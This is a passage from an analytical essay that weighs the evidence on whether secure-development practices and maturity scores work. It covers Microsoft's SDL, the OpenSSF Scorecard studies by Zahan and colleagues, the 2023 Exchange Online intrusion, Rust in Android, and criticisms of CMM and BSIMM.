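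Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims about the SDL and noted that the samples were small. Later the same year, though little in the published data had changed, Howard answered the question of whether the SDL works with "a resounding Yes!" and put the reduction in security defects at 50 to 60%.

### The better evidence

Two comparisons avoid some of these problems. In the year to June 2005, customers were running both Service Pack 1 and Service Pack 2 of Windows XP, and Microsoft issued 35 bulletins for the first and 18 for the second. Both versions faced much the same attackers over the same months, and Microsoft applied the same bulletin rules to both, so an industry-wide trend cannot explain the gap. Some of the gap will come from default settings, and Service Pack 2 was not built under a complete SDL. Still, this fall of about half is more convincing than a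 larger fall between products released three years apart.

The other comparison comes from outside Microsoft. Dan Kaminsky, Adam Cecchetti and Mike Eddington fuzzed successive versions of Microsoft Office and found 126 exploitable or probably exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010, a drop of 94%. Dark Reading reported the results in *Financial Services Industry Employs Microsoft SDL In New Secure Software Model*. The researchers gave every version the same attention, so the number of people using each one did not affect the comparison. They also counted the flaws themselves, so the results did not depend on Microsoft's ratings.

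The SDL itself required fuzzing, so Microsoft had already been looking for the kind of flaw that the test detects, in much the same way. The test may therefore overstate the improvement in the newer versions. It would also miss design flaws, such as a missing permission check. Finally, the study compares versions seven years apart, and compilers and tools improved everywhere in that time, which may explain some of the improvement.

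Microsoft's (2011) *SDL Progress Report*, covering 2004 to 2010, contains less evidence of progress than its title suggests. It gives the programme's history and a survey of 41 popular applications from Microsoft and others. Of these, 71% fully used one of the defences built into Windows and 34% fully used another, address space layout randomisation, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a target in memory. These figures measure security practices, largely at other companies, rather than vulnerabilities.

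At a hacking contest in March 2011, a researcher broke into Internet Explorer 8 by combining three flaws. In an interview about the report for *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks* (Schwartz, 2011), David Ladd of Microsoft's SDL team said the company had already found and removed two of them from version 9, and offered this as proof that careful review works. The case is at least as good an argument against that claim, because Microsoft built version 8 under the mandatory SDL and released it with all three flaws.

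On a mailing list that week, Steven Christey (2011) suggested looking at the kinds of flaw instead of the number. By then, researchers were mostly finding obscure flaws in Microsoft's products, such as programs using memory after releasing it, and the simple overflows of earlier years had become less common. Christey thought this suggested a noticeable improvement, because researchers find exotic flaws in a vendor's products when the easy ones are gone.

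Microsoft's software probably became harder to break into between 2002 and 2010, and its security work probably deserves a good part of the credit. The fairer comparisons suggest that reported flaws fell by around half. The evidence doesn't show how much each part of the SDL contributed. Lipner and Howard's colleagues thought threat modelling mattered most and that penetration testing was not the way to achieve security, but they labelled this as opinion. Yet outside penetration testing is popular among BSIMM companies.

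### The 2023 intrusion

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove who a user is. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's validation code made it work for business and government accounts too.

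The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure contributed to an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and when the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had moved away from the priorities in Gates's 2002 email.

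One incident is weak evidence about the rate of vulnerabilities, and the board did not test whether the SDL reduces flaws in shipped software. Design review and testing are meant to catch mistakes like the validation error. The forgotten key, however, was a failure in how Microsoft ran a service after release, and the SDL's classic phases mainly cover building a product. A company with an excellent development process could therefore still expose its customers' mail through such a lapse.

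Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the review, tying part of senior executives' pay to security. The initiative's progress reports consist largely of coverage figures. According to the November 2025 report, 99.6% of employees and devices used phishing-resistant sign-in. High coverage is useful because this control blocks a common route into a company, but the figure again measures a practice rather than an outcome.

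### Changing the material

The SDL asks people to write C and C++ more carefully. These languages let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, and many of the exotic flaws on Christey's list are errors of this type. Microsoft's security engineers reported in 2019 that such errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year, a share that had barely changed in over a decade. The total number of vulnerabilities could still have fallen, but the steady share suggests that care alone had not solved the problem.

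Google took another approach with Android, its phone operating system. It left most of the old code alone and began writing new code in languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors before the program can run. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and projected 36 for 2024. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

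Google reported in November 2025 that Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which the company had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

This is also one company's account of its own product, and the Rust code is younger, so researchers have had less time to find flaws in it. But it would take a very large confounder to explain a factor of several thousand, and there is a known mechanism: the compiler applies the same check to every line, so it catches errors that a reviewer can miss. The gain is narrow, because Rust doesn't address problems like a signing key that nobody replaces or a design that trusts the wrong user.

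### The SDL for AI

In February 2026 Microsoft announced an extension of the SDL to AI systems. It covers threat modelling for AI, monitoring of AI systems in use, protection of what an AI system remembers between sessions, identities and permissions for AI agents, model publishing, and ways to shut a system down. Most of these adapt familiar security steps to products that contain a model. None of the twelve core practices in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the SDL, which run from staff training to incident response, is specific to AI.

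The announcement included no outcome figures. The question-and-answer page claims that the SDL has reduced vulnerabilities in flagship products, but it gives no numbers and is not about AI. In 2005 Microsoft could at least compare Windows Server 2003 with Windows 2000. Many AI products have no comparable earlier version, and their makers have not settled on what to count, since an AI agent that an attacker talks into leaking a file may not contain a bug that anyone can patch. The Office study suggests that developers could get around this by keeping the versions from before and after the new practices and having outsiders run the same attacks on both.

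## Do higher practice scores go with better security?

Microsoft's record covers one company, and it can't show how that company would have fared with weaker practices. A statistical test needs many projects, each with a practice score and a count of security problems. Such data is rare for commercial software because companies keep their development records private. Open-source projects do most of their work in public, and researchers at North Carolina State University have used them to run the test twice. In 2022 they found that projects with higher practice scores had more reported vulnerabilities, but in 2025 they found that such projects had fewer.

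### How the OpenSSF Scorecard works

Both studies use Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Scorecard runs 18 checks on a project's repository, the online store of its code and every change to it, and involves no interviews. One check is whether someone other than the author approved recent changes. Others look for a fuzzing tool or a file that tells outsiders how to report a flaw. OpenSSF scans a million widely used projects every week and publishes the results.

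Each check produces a score from 0 to 10. The aggregate score is an average weighted by risk, with a weight of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk checks, 5 for medium-risk checks and 2.5 for low-risk checks. When the tool cannot reach a conclusion, for example because a project has published no releases whose signatures it could verify, it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average.

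The tool's documentation includes sample results for a test project, in which 13 of 16 checks produced a mark.

| Risk level | Weight | Marks | Sum of marks | Sum × weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.5 | No binary files 10, protected branches 9, code review 10, update tool 0, maintained 1, read-only tokens 10, no known vulnerabilities 10 | 50 | 375 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing 0, pinned dependencies 8, static analysis 0, security policy 0 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
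| Low | 2.5 | Best-practices badge 0, contributors from several organisations 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | | | | 415 | 77.5 |

The aggregate score is 415 ÷ 77.5, or 5.4. If the three inconclusive checks counted as zeros, it would be 4.5. *Open source security practices*, a 2023 analysis by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, counts inconclusive results as zeros.

The documentation lists a score of 7.9 for this project, which the current weights cannot produce. The sample probably comes from an older version of the tool. OpenSSF warns that scores change as it adds and refines checks, and that an aggregate score cannot be used to tell which practices a project follows.

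Most of the checks measure practices, but the one for known vulnerabilities measures an outcome. It searches a public database for unfixed flaws in the project and in the outside code it depends on. A project with no flaws gets 10, one flaw gets it 9, and ten or more get it 0.

### The 2022 study

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) started with Scorecard results for about 767,000 packages on npm and 191,000 on PyPI, the main public registries of reusable code for JavaScript and Python. They searched two vulnerability databases and kept only the packages with at least one reported vulnerability. That left 2,422 packages, about 0.25% of the total, with 5,916 vulnerabilities between them.

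They then built four statistical models to predict a package's number of vulnerabilities from its scores on the individual checks. Three of the models accounted for 9%, 11% and 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages, a measure called R-squared. The fourth did slightly worse than predicting the average for every package.

A fifth model used only the aggregate score. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected packages with higher scores to have fewer. That is a sizeable difference, since the packages averaged about two vulnerabilities. But the score accounted for only 4% of the variation, so it is of very little use for predicting how many vulnerabilities a particular package has.

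Zahan and colleagues nevertheless named four practices as the most important (active maintenance, code review, protected branches and a published security policy) and concluded that adopting them would make packages more secure. Their results do not support this advice. They ranked practices by how much each one helped a model predict the number of vulnerabilities, whether the practice was linked to more vulnerabilities or fewer. A practice can therefore rank near the top because the projects that follow it have more vulnerabilities.

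The researchers favored popularity as the explanation for the rise. On average, each package in the sample had 72 million downloads and 427 other packages that depended directly on it. Popular projects attract more people who look for flaws, as Windows does, and they can also attract the people and money needed for good practices. Popularity is therefore a confounder, and the models did not control for it. *DCI* (2026), a paper on judging the trustworthiness of open-source components, still cites the 2022 finding with this explanation.

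### What a vulnerability count leaves out

A vulnerability appears in a database only after somebody has looked for it, found it and reported it. Zahan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers applied five detection techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, and identified 1,047 vulnerabilities. The public record at the time listed 11. Another study they cite found that 39% of the vulnerabilities it examined in the Linux kernel, and 62% of those in the MySQL database, were in bug reports but missing from the common vulnerability databases.

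Under-reporting almost certainly affects some projects more than others, which distorts the statistics. A project that runs a fuzzing tool finds flaws that others miss, and a project with a security policy tells outsiders where to report the flaws they find. Both practices raise a project's Scorecard score and lengthen its public record of flaws. A neglected package may have a clean record because nobody has looked for flaws in it. The same problem affects any comparison of vulnerability counts, including Microsoft's, although fuzzing several versions of Office with equal effort largely avoided it.

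The results are also hard to interpret because the 2022 count covered every vulnerability reported over a package's lifetime, while many of the Scorecard checks cover only the previous 90 days. A project that had many vulnerabilities reported in 2019 and then improved its practices could have both a high score and a high count in 2022. Its good practices would then look like a cause of the vulnerabilities.

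### The 2025 study

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, changed most of this design. They started with 2.1 million npm packages and removed those that had no GitHub repository, had no dependencies, or were not used by any other package. They also removed packages that shared a repository, because Scorecard gives one score to the whole repository. Scorecard produced results for 146,951 of the remaining packages.

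They measured three outcomes for these projects:

- **Open vulnerabilities:** the number of known, unfixed flaws in the project or anywhere in its chain of dependencies.
- **Repair time:** how long, on average, the project goes on using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version is available.
- **Update time:** how long it goes on using any outdated dependency.

The average project had 16.4 open vulnerabilities, but the median was one, so a minority of projects with many vulnerabilities pulled the average up. Average repair time was 1,085 days, or about three years. Only 15% of the projects had a repair time, since it requires a dependency with both a known flaw and a published fix. Average update time was 634 days.

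The new study also controlled for developer activity, downloads, age, size and number of dependencies. It first used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with the score while holding the other factors constant. It then used propensity score matching. The researchers estimated how likely each project was to be a high scorer, given factors such as its size, age and popularity, paired each high scorer with a low scorer that had almost the same likelihood, and compared the outcomes of the two groups. In the winter tyre example, this means comparing each driver who fitted the tyres with one who didn't but who drives a similar car on a similarly icy road. Matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how cautious the drivers are.

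In the regressions, higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities, shorter update times and shorter repair times. After matching, high scorers still did better on the first two, but their repair times were 75 days longer. Zahan and Williams suggested that security practices might slow down small projects, which have few people to do the extra work.

The researchers have since revised the analysis, and the finding on repair time has reversed. They added a third author and retitled the paper *Assumptions to Evidence*. The new figures also appear in Zahan's (2025) dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*.

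| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 146,951 | 145,817 |
| Definition of a high scorer | Above the median | Top quarter, with a score of 3 or more |
| Open vulnerabilities, high scorers against matched low scorers | 1.9 fewer | 5.2 fewer |
| Repair time | 75 days longer | 217 days shorter |
| Update time | 0.5 shorter, with no unit stated | 52 days shorter |

The revised differences are roughly a third fewer open vulnerabilities, a fifth shorter repair time and 8% shorter update time, relative to the averages in the first version. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences are narrow, at 4.7 to 5.7 vulnerabilities, 193 to 242 days for repair and 45 to 60 days for updates.

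These intervals account for chance in the sample but not for choices made in the analysis, which clearly affected the results. Between versions, the researchers changed the cutoff between high and low scorers, added a control for how recently the project had changed, and switched to a simpler way of calculating the difference between matched groups. Zahan tried the median, the top third and the top quarter as cutoffs and chose the top quarter, but does not explain which change reversed the repair result. Reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate from 75 days slower to 217 days faster, so the link between scores and repair time is still unsettled.

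The revised version of Zahan and Williams's paper is better in some respects. In the first version, they interpreted a regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. Their model uses a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient means about 75% fewer. They dropped that model in the revision because its calculations did not converge. The replacement has a coefficient of −0.20, which means about 18% fewer open vulnerabilities per point and is easier to believe.

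Even in the revised version, the result for update time depends on which projects are compared. Across all the projects, each extra point went with updates about 3% slower. Higher scores went with faster updates only among the matched projects, by about 4% per point. High scorers had fewer open vulnerabilities in every subgroup, but small projects with high scores took 146 days longer to update than comparable low scorers, and inactive ones took 212 days longer.

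The researchers measured scores and outcomes only once, and Zahan acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the practices came before the improvement. Maintainers who are not busy with security problems may have more time to set up code review.

### Is part of the result circular?

The aggregate score appears to include Scorecard's check for known vulnerabilities, since Zahan and Williams describe the score as a weighted average of all 18 checks. They dropped the vulnerability check when they examined practices one by one, because it duplicates the outcome, but neither version of the study describes recalculating the aggregate without it. The revised version took its count of open vulnerabilities from that check. A project with many open vulnerabilities would therefore have a lower aggregate score for that reason alone.

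The effect could be large. In the worked example above, having ten or more known vulnerabilities instead of none would lower the aggregate from 5.4 to 4.4. The check carries more weight in a typical npm project, where fewer of the other checks produce a score. If a project has no automated GitHub workflows, releases or pull requests (proposed changes that others can review), about 12 checks count, with a total weight of 67.5, and the vulnerability check can move the score by 1.1 points. The median score in the revised study was 2.0, and the top quarter began at 3. A project with a score of 2.0 and ten open vulnerabilities could thus join the high scorers by clearing the vulnerabilities alone.

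Some of the gap of 5.2 vulnerabilities is therefore circular, because the scores already include a check for vulnerabilities. How much is unknown, but it would be easy to find out by recalculating the scores without that check, and Zahan has made the dataset available.

Circularity is a poor explanation for the results on repair and update times. In the revised data, projects with more open vulnerabilities tended to have somewhat shorter times, so including the check for open vulnerabilities in the score should, if anything, make high scorers look slower. Circularity doesn't affect the 2022 study either, because the check found no open vulnerabilities in any of its packages and so could not separate high scorers from low ones.

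The same doubt applies to Sonatype's earlier claim that Scorecard checks were "highly predictive of vulnerability status". Its model sorted 12,786 Java projects into those with known vulnerabilities and those without. Zahan and colleagues could not establish whether Sonatype had removed unsuitable checks before building the model. Sorting projects into two groups also does not show whether a given practice goes with more flaws or fewer.

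### Why the sign flipped

Zahan and Williams attribute the 2022 result partly to its small dataset. But the study covered 2,422 packages, and the probability of seeing a link that strong by chance was below one in a thousand, so a larger sample alone should have made the estimate more precise without reversing it. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not compare them with packages that had none.

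Control variables may also explain part of the difference between the 2022 and 2025 results, because the 2022 models did not control for popularity. But they cannot explain all of it. When the researchers grouped the 2025 projects by score, before applying any controls, the average number of open vulnerabilities already fell sharply as scores rose.

The biggest change was in which flaws they counted. In 2022 they counted every flaw ever reported in a package's own code, including those long since fixed. In 2025 they counted flaws that were still open, and most of these must have come from dependencies, since only about 0.1% of npm packages have a reported vulnerability of their own. A project that looks hard for flaws in its code, then reports and fixes all 20 it finds, has 20 vulnerabilities by the 2022 method and none by the 2025 method. A neglected project with no reported flaws of its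 own, but with five outdated dependencies that have known vulnerabilities, has none by the 2022 method and at least five by the 2025 method.

Both findings could be correct, because well-run projects may have more flaws on record but fewer left open. Open flaws matter more to someone choosing which software to install, so the 2025 count is probably the better outcome measure, despite the circularity in the comparison.

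### Practices that look harmful, and a licence that looks protective

In both versions of the 2025 study, projects with high marks for code review did worse on all three outcomes than matched projects with low marks, with more open vulnerabilities, slower repairs and slower updates. The researchers suggest that review helps projects find more flaws, and they cite US government guidance that a rise in reported vulnerabilities can be a healthy sign.

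This explanation fits the 2022 count much better. Reviewing your own changes does not reveal more known flaws in other people's packages, and it should not make you slower to install fixes. More likely, the matching left some differences between the groups. Code review is closely correlated with having many contributors (0.61 in the first version), and one-person projects almost always fail the check because they have nobody else to approve a change. In the revised study, projects with tools that automatically propose dependency updates also had more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because projects with many dependencies are more likely to install those tools.

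The licence check is misleading in the opposite direction. In the revised study, projects that declared a licence had fewer open vulnerabilities, faster repairs and faster updates. But a licence is a legal notice about who may use the code, and Zahan agrees that it has no inherent connection with security. It probably reflects how conscientious the maintainers are, which none of the control variables captures. If so, conscientiousness can also make any other practice, and the aggregate score, look protective.

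Few projects in the study had high scores. About 87% received no marks for active maintenance, and only 2% received full marks for code review. The low scores are partly due to the tool, since Scorecard recognises only three static analysis products and gives a project that uses any other a zero for static analysis. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median score of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large, long-established open-source organisation, and 2.9 for software that researchers write for their own work. The 2025 study therefore mostly compares projects that have a few visible practices with projects that have hardly any, and it offers little guidance to a team deciding whether to raise its score from 7 to 8.

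### Evidence from organisations

A repository is also much simpler than a company, which is what BSIMM and SAMM rate. The closest test of a maturity model at that level concerns quality in general. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compares 30 products from one large IT company by their level on the Capability Maturity Model. Products from more mature processes had higher quality. Maturity took extra effort, but having fewer defects to correct saved more, so the products took less time and work overall.

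Studying a single company removes many confounders, such as differences in industry and management. But it also limits the sample to 30, and the company would have gained experience and better tools over the years regardless of its maturity level. The study also provides no direct evidence about security. Ordinary defects usually show up when people use the product, while a security flaw can go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it.

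*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared US healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure with those that invested after one. Proactive investment was associated with fewer later failures and was more cost-effective, but it helped less when outside pressure, such as regulation, had prompted it. The study doesn't prove that early spending prevented the failures, because organisations that act early may also be better managed in other ways. The finding about outside pressure still suggests a weakness in maturity scores. An assessor gives the same credit to a company that adopted a practice because it saw a need and to one that adopted it to satisfy a customer, although the practice may be less effective in the second company.

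Insurers arguably hold the best outcome data, because a claim means a company has suffered a loss. Applicants for cyber insurance fill in questionnaires about their security, and the insurer or broker can later compare the answers with the claims. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did this in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Hardening, or setting up systems with secure configurations and as few openings as possible, had the strongest link with fewer incidents, ahead of better-known measures such as multi-factor authentication.

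Questionnaire answers are less reliable than insurance claims because applicants have a reason to make their security look good. A broker that sells security advice also has a stake in the findings. The method is still promising because it compares many companies on the same questions and uses an outcome that doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for flaws. However, its results should be treated as evidence only about failures that lead to claims, since a company may ship vulnerable software for years while its customers bear the losses.

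Surveys of software teams offer weaker support. Zahan describes a 2022 survey of software professionals by Google's DORA team, which found that practices for securing the software supply chain were associated with faster response and deployment. Respondents also expected fewer vulnerabilities, which is not the same as measuring fewer.

None of this research tests BSIMM or SAMM scores. In 2022, Zahan and colleagues reviewed the main security guidelines and frameworks, including BSIMM and the US government's Secure Software Development Framework, which draws on both BSIMM and SAMM. They concluded that none had demonstrated which practices improve security. Three years later, Zahan's dissertation still found that little was known about how well recommended practices work. Zahan used password rules as a warning. Experts long assumed that requiring capitals, numbers and symbols helped, until studies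 showed that people responded with predictable passwords and small variations on old ones.

A direct test of BSIMM looks feasible. Black Duck holds dated assessments, and some breaches and vulnerabilities are public. A researcher with access to the assessments could follow the same companies over time and see whether they adopted the practices before their security improved, which neither Scorecard study could do.

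## Which criticisms of maturity scoring hold up?

Until someone runs that test, critics and defenders of maturity scores have to argue from incomplete evidence. They have done so since the late 1980s, when US defence officials began to judge software contractors by their level on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Some objections concern the CMM's five levels and matter little for a survey like BSIMM, but others apply to both.

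### One ladder for everyone

Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan criticized the government's evaluations in 1991. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) recalled that evaluators derived a company's level from 85 yes/no questions. The two critics thought this was far too little data for a level that could shut a company out of federal contracts. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) had replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* that the Software Engineering Institute told evaluators not to base contract recommendations on the level. But a buyer who has a one-digit level for every bidder will be tempted to use it.

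James Bach, who worked on software processes at the packaged-software maker Borland, objected to the levels themselves. To reach level 2, a company must, among other things, formally manage its requirements documents. Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, pointed out that companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Borland rarely did this, so the CMM would probably put them at the same level as a failing start-up. IBM scored high, according to a government auditor Bach had spoken to, yet it had made a mess of a large air traffic control project.

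In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis replied to Bach that no rule stops a company from adopting a practice from a higher level, but the practice may not last. Teams drop peer review of code, for example, as soon as managers impose an absurd schedule, even though it is very effective. Curtis argued that a company should therefore first learn to set schedules it can keep. He added that IBM officials blamed the air traffic control failure on bypassing many of their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic deadline.

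That defence is awkward because, by Humphrey's own test, a group that drops its procedures in a crisis belongs near the bottom of the scale. Either the high rating was wrong, or the customer couldn't use it to predict how the group would behave under pressure.

Bach's evidence is also selective, because a list of successful level 1 companies leaves out those that failed. Harter and colleagues later found that products from more mature processes had higher quality. In trials of a similar international standard, projects rated higher on analysing requirements performed better, but only in organisations with more than 50 IT staff. These findings support part of each argument, since higher maturity seems to improve results, though perhaps not for every organisation.

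Both sets of critics eventually accepted the list of practices. By 1999 Bach considered the CMM useful and harmless as a list of issues to address, and objected only when companies adopted it as a philosophy. Bollinger and McGowan came to see its successor, CMMI, as a collection of reasonable practices that are necessary but not sufficient.

The best-known recent version of the objection comes from the founders of DORA, the survey programme now run by Google. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, gave four reasons to abandon maturity models:

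- They encourage an organisation to reach a "mature" state and then consider itself done.
- They prescribe the same steps for every team, whatever its circumstances.
- Most measure skills or installed tools without linking them to results.
- They set a fixed standard in an industry where last year's high performance is no longer good enough.

Forsgren and colleagues would rather measure capabilities, practices or ways of working that are associated with better results. They identified 24, including automated testing and working in small batches, and advised each team to improve the ones that would help it most.

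The first, second and fourth reasons apply more to the CMM than to its successors. Even the CMM's top level consists of continuous improvement. OWASP lets each SAMM user set its own targets, and BSIMM assigns levels to activities, not to companies, and revises those levels as the industry changes. Levels can also help with planning. Martin Fowler's *Maturity Model* suggests that a consultant who has taken seven clients from level 2 to level 3 can give the next one a rough idea of how long it will take, although such estimates are as crude as the model.

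The third reason applies fully to both SAMM and BSIMM, since neither score includes results. But the evidence for the alternative, linking practices to outcomes, also has limits. Forsgren and colleagues collected 23,000 survey responses from people at more than 2,000 organisations, recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. In the book's foreword, Fowler cautioned that the surveys capture subjective perceptions and wanted other teams to confirm the results by other methods. The same people reported both the practices and the performance, so an optimistic respondent would rate both too highly. Linking the two is the right approach, but it needs outcome data from a separate source.

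### Playing to the score

When a score decides who wins a contract, people start to game it. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) describes how contractors distorted their evaluations by giving deliberately vague or overly detailed answers, offering unsuitable projects as samples and coaching their staff.

Bach, a critic of the CMM, called the pursuit of higher levels "level envy". Curtis, who helped write the model, admitted that executives at respected companies had gone around repeating "Level 5 by 1995!" and then lowered the goal to level 2 or 3 as the date approached. He also said that everyone involved in a follow-up assessment wants the higher rating, so nobody has much interest in finding real problems, and the staff give canned answers. This is one of the best-supported objections because a critic and an author of the model agree on it.

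BSIMM is less exposed to polished answers. Companies volunteer, their individual results are confidential, and coaching 20 interviewees in different jobs is harder than coaching one manager. But when Synopsys ran the survey, it told customers that scoring well "differentiates your company as a security leader" and suggested they report their results to their own customers, partners and regulators. A company that follows this advice has the same reason to polish its answers that defence contractors had.

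A company can also adopt a practice for show without lying to anyone, for example by buying a security product that its staff never learn to use. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked for the effects of this in US hospitals. For each year from 2005 to 2013, they counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls and data encryption, each hospital had in service, and matched the counts to publicly reported data breaches. Like a BSIMM score, the count gives one point per item.

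The researchers expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches, but those hospitals were more likely to have a breach at the start of the period. There was weaker evidence that the gap widened over time. The result hardly changed when the researchers compared each year's technology with later years' breaches to account for the possibility that hospitals bought technology because of a breach.

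Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two hidden groups. In one group, which they called substantive adopters because security was part of their daily work, the likelihood of a breach rose in the first year and then levelled off. In the other, which they called symbolic adopters, it climbed steeply, and faster in hospitals with more technologies.

Nobody observed whether any hospital had adopted anything for show. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so the finding that "symbolic" adopters had more breaches follows largely from how they were grouped. Better support for the label is that the group had six of the seven features the researchers had predicted from theory, such as being more often small, old and run for profit. But small hospitals may also have more breaches because they can't afford enough security staff, rather than because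 they adopt things for show.

Angst and colleagues counted a breach anywhere in a hospital group against every hospital in it, so the study's 938 breaches are not a count of separate incidents. The 202 they recorded for 2006 could come from far fewer events.

So it's plausible that organizations adopt security for show, but this study doesn't establish it. The study provides good evidence that the number of installed technologies can rise without breaches falling.

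### Why averages mislead

Suppose two companies are rated from 0 to 3 on three practices: securing their own code, checking the outside components they use, and protecting the system that builds their software. Company A scores 3, 3 and 0. Company B scores 2, 2 and 2. Both average 2, but A's average hides the kind of gap OWASP warns about, and an attacker can get in through its build system.

Some invented numbers make the comparison more precise. Say that a practice at level 3 stops 90% of attacks, one at level 2 stops 70%, and one at level 0 stops none. The attacker's chance of success is then:

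| What the attacker does | Company A (3, 3, 0) | Company B (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the weakest of three separate routes | 100% | 30% |
| Tries all three routes | 100% | 66% |
| Picks one route at random | 40% | 30% |
| Has to get past all three defences in turn | 1% | 2.7% |

Company A is safer in the last row, where the practices are successive layers against the same flaw, such as a design review, a code review and a test that could each catch it. Two excellent layers can make up for a missing third. The warning that an attacker needs only the zero therefore holds for separate routes but not for layers. The average is a poor guide in both cases because it rates the two companies as equal.

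The average also depends on arbitrary numbering. If these levels have only an order, like the CMM's, they could just as well be numbered 0, 1, 2 and 5, which gives A an average of 3.3 and B 2. Numbering them 0, 1, 3 and 4 gives A 2.7 and B 3, which reverses the ranking even though neither company has changed.

Under the CMM, a company reaches a level only when it meets all of that level's goals, so one serious gap can keep it at a lower level. This is safer than averaging when an attacker could exploit the gap, but it discards a lot of information, which is how Microsoft could get the same rating as the failing start-up. BSIMM counts activities instead, and its total is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which activities a company does. Two companies could each score 47, the BSIMM15 average, without sharing a single activity, because the list has 128.

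The objection to total scores is correct, but a reader can ignore the total and look at the separate results. This remedy seems to be widely known. Curtis wrote that the institute trained evaluators to compare bidders' profiles of strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring levels, and OWASP and Black Duck also report results for each practice.

### Common practice and good practice

A year after BSIMM's launch, its creators McGraw, Chess and Migues warned in *What Works in Software Security* that readers should not necessarily adopt an activity just because it was common. They listed the 15 activities most often seen at the 30 companies then in the survey. Twenty of the 30 used automated code review tools, and they suggested this might be because the vendors' marketing was very effective, because companies thought a tool alone would solve the problem, or because code review was a good idea.

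This passage is candid, but the article's title promises to tell readers what works. Most of what BSIMM's authors and publishers have written has the same tension. In another article on the second edition, published on InformIT, BSIMM's authors contrasted their survey with prescriptive, "faith-based" approaches. Weir, Migues and Williams made the same distinction more politely, describing prescriptive models as a way to compare a company with a preconceived approach. A survey rests on more observation than a list of recommendations does, but moving from "many companies do this" to "you should do this" also takes faith that those companies are right.

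BSIMM's marketing repeatedly presents the survey as evidence of what works, but the survey has no measure of success. Black Duck calls BSIMM a "what works" report, and Freeman (2023), in *BSIMM14*, a post on the Synopsys blog, promised information on "what's working, what isn't". Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* page calls the model descriptive and, in the same sentence, calls the participants' security programmes successful. The brochure with the BSIMM15 scorecard offers to teach customers the core activities that "all successful initiatives undertake", but no activity on that scorecard appears at all 121 companies.

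*Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2016) makes the strongest claims, presenting four "indisputable facts" from the 78 companies then in BSIMM and concluding that "we know what to do for software security". One of these facts is that a company needs a software security group, because nobody had seen a company carry out the activities successfully without one. But BSIMM only admits companies that have such a group, so its assessors could not have seen this. The paper also compares the 11 highest-scoring companies with the 11 lowest. The top companies averaged 10,000 developers and had run their programmes for nearly seven years, against 600 developers and just over one year at the bottom. The two groups are so different that the comparison can't show which activities would benefit a small company with a new programme.

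A company's score also depends on which activities the list includes. SAFECode, an industry group that publishes its own guidance on secure development, argued in *Interpreting the BSIMM* that the survey covers much more than secure engineering and is in many ways weighted towards operational security and compliance. A company that puts most of its effort into engineering could therefore look less mature than it is.

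BSIMM is no exception among maturity models. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* cites a review of 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017, of which only 12 dealt with models that had been validated. Popular practices can also fail to improve results. Forsgren and colleagues found that having a change approval board, a committee that signs off changes before they go live, did not predict how well an organisation delivered software or performed overall. They did not measure security, but a survey of common practices would still have credited an organisation for having a board.

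The defence that BSIMM only describes what firms do holds for the model itself but is weak for the way its publishers sell it. This mismatch is the most serious objection to BSIMM, and it can be answered only with outcome data.

### Presence, quality and the assessor's judgement

Bach also complained that a formal process guarantees nothing. In his experience, formalising often left a company with two processes, a simplified official one and a richer one that people followed in secret. An assessor who credits the official process may therefore be crediting documents that don't describe how people work.

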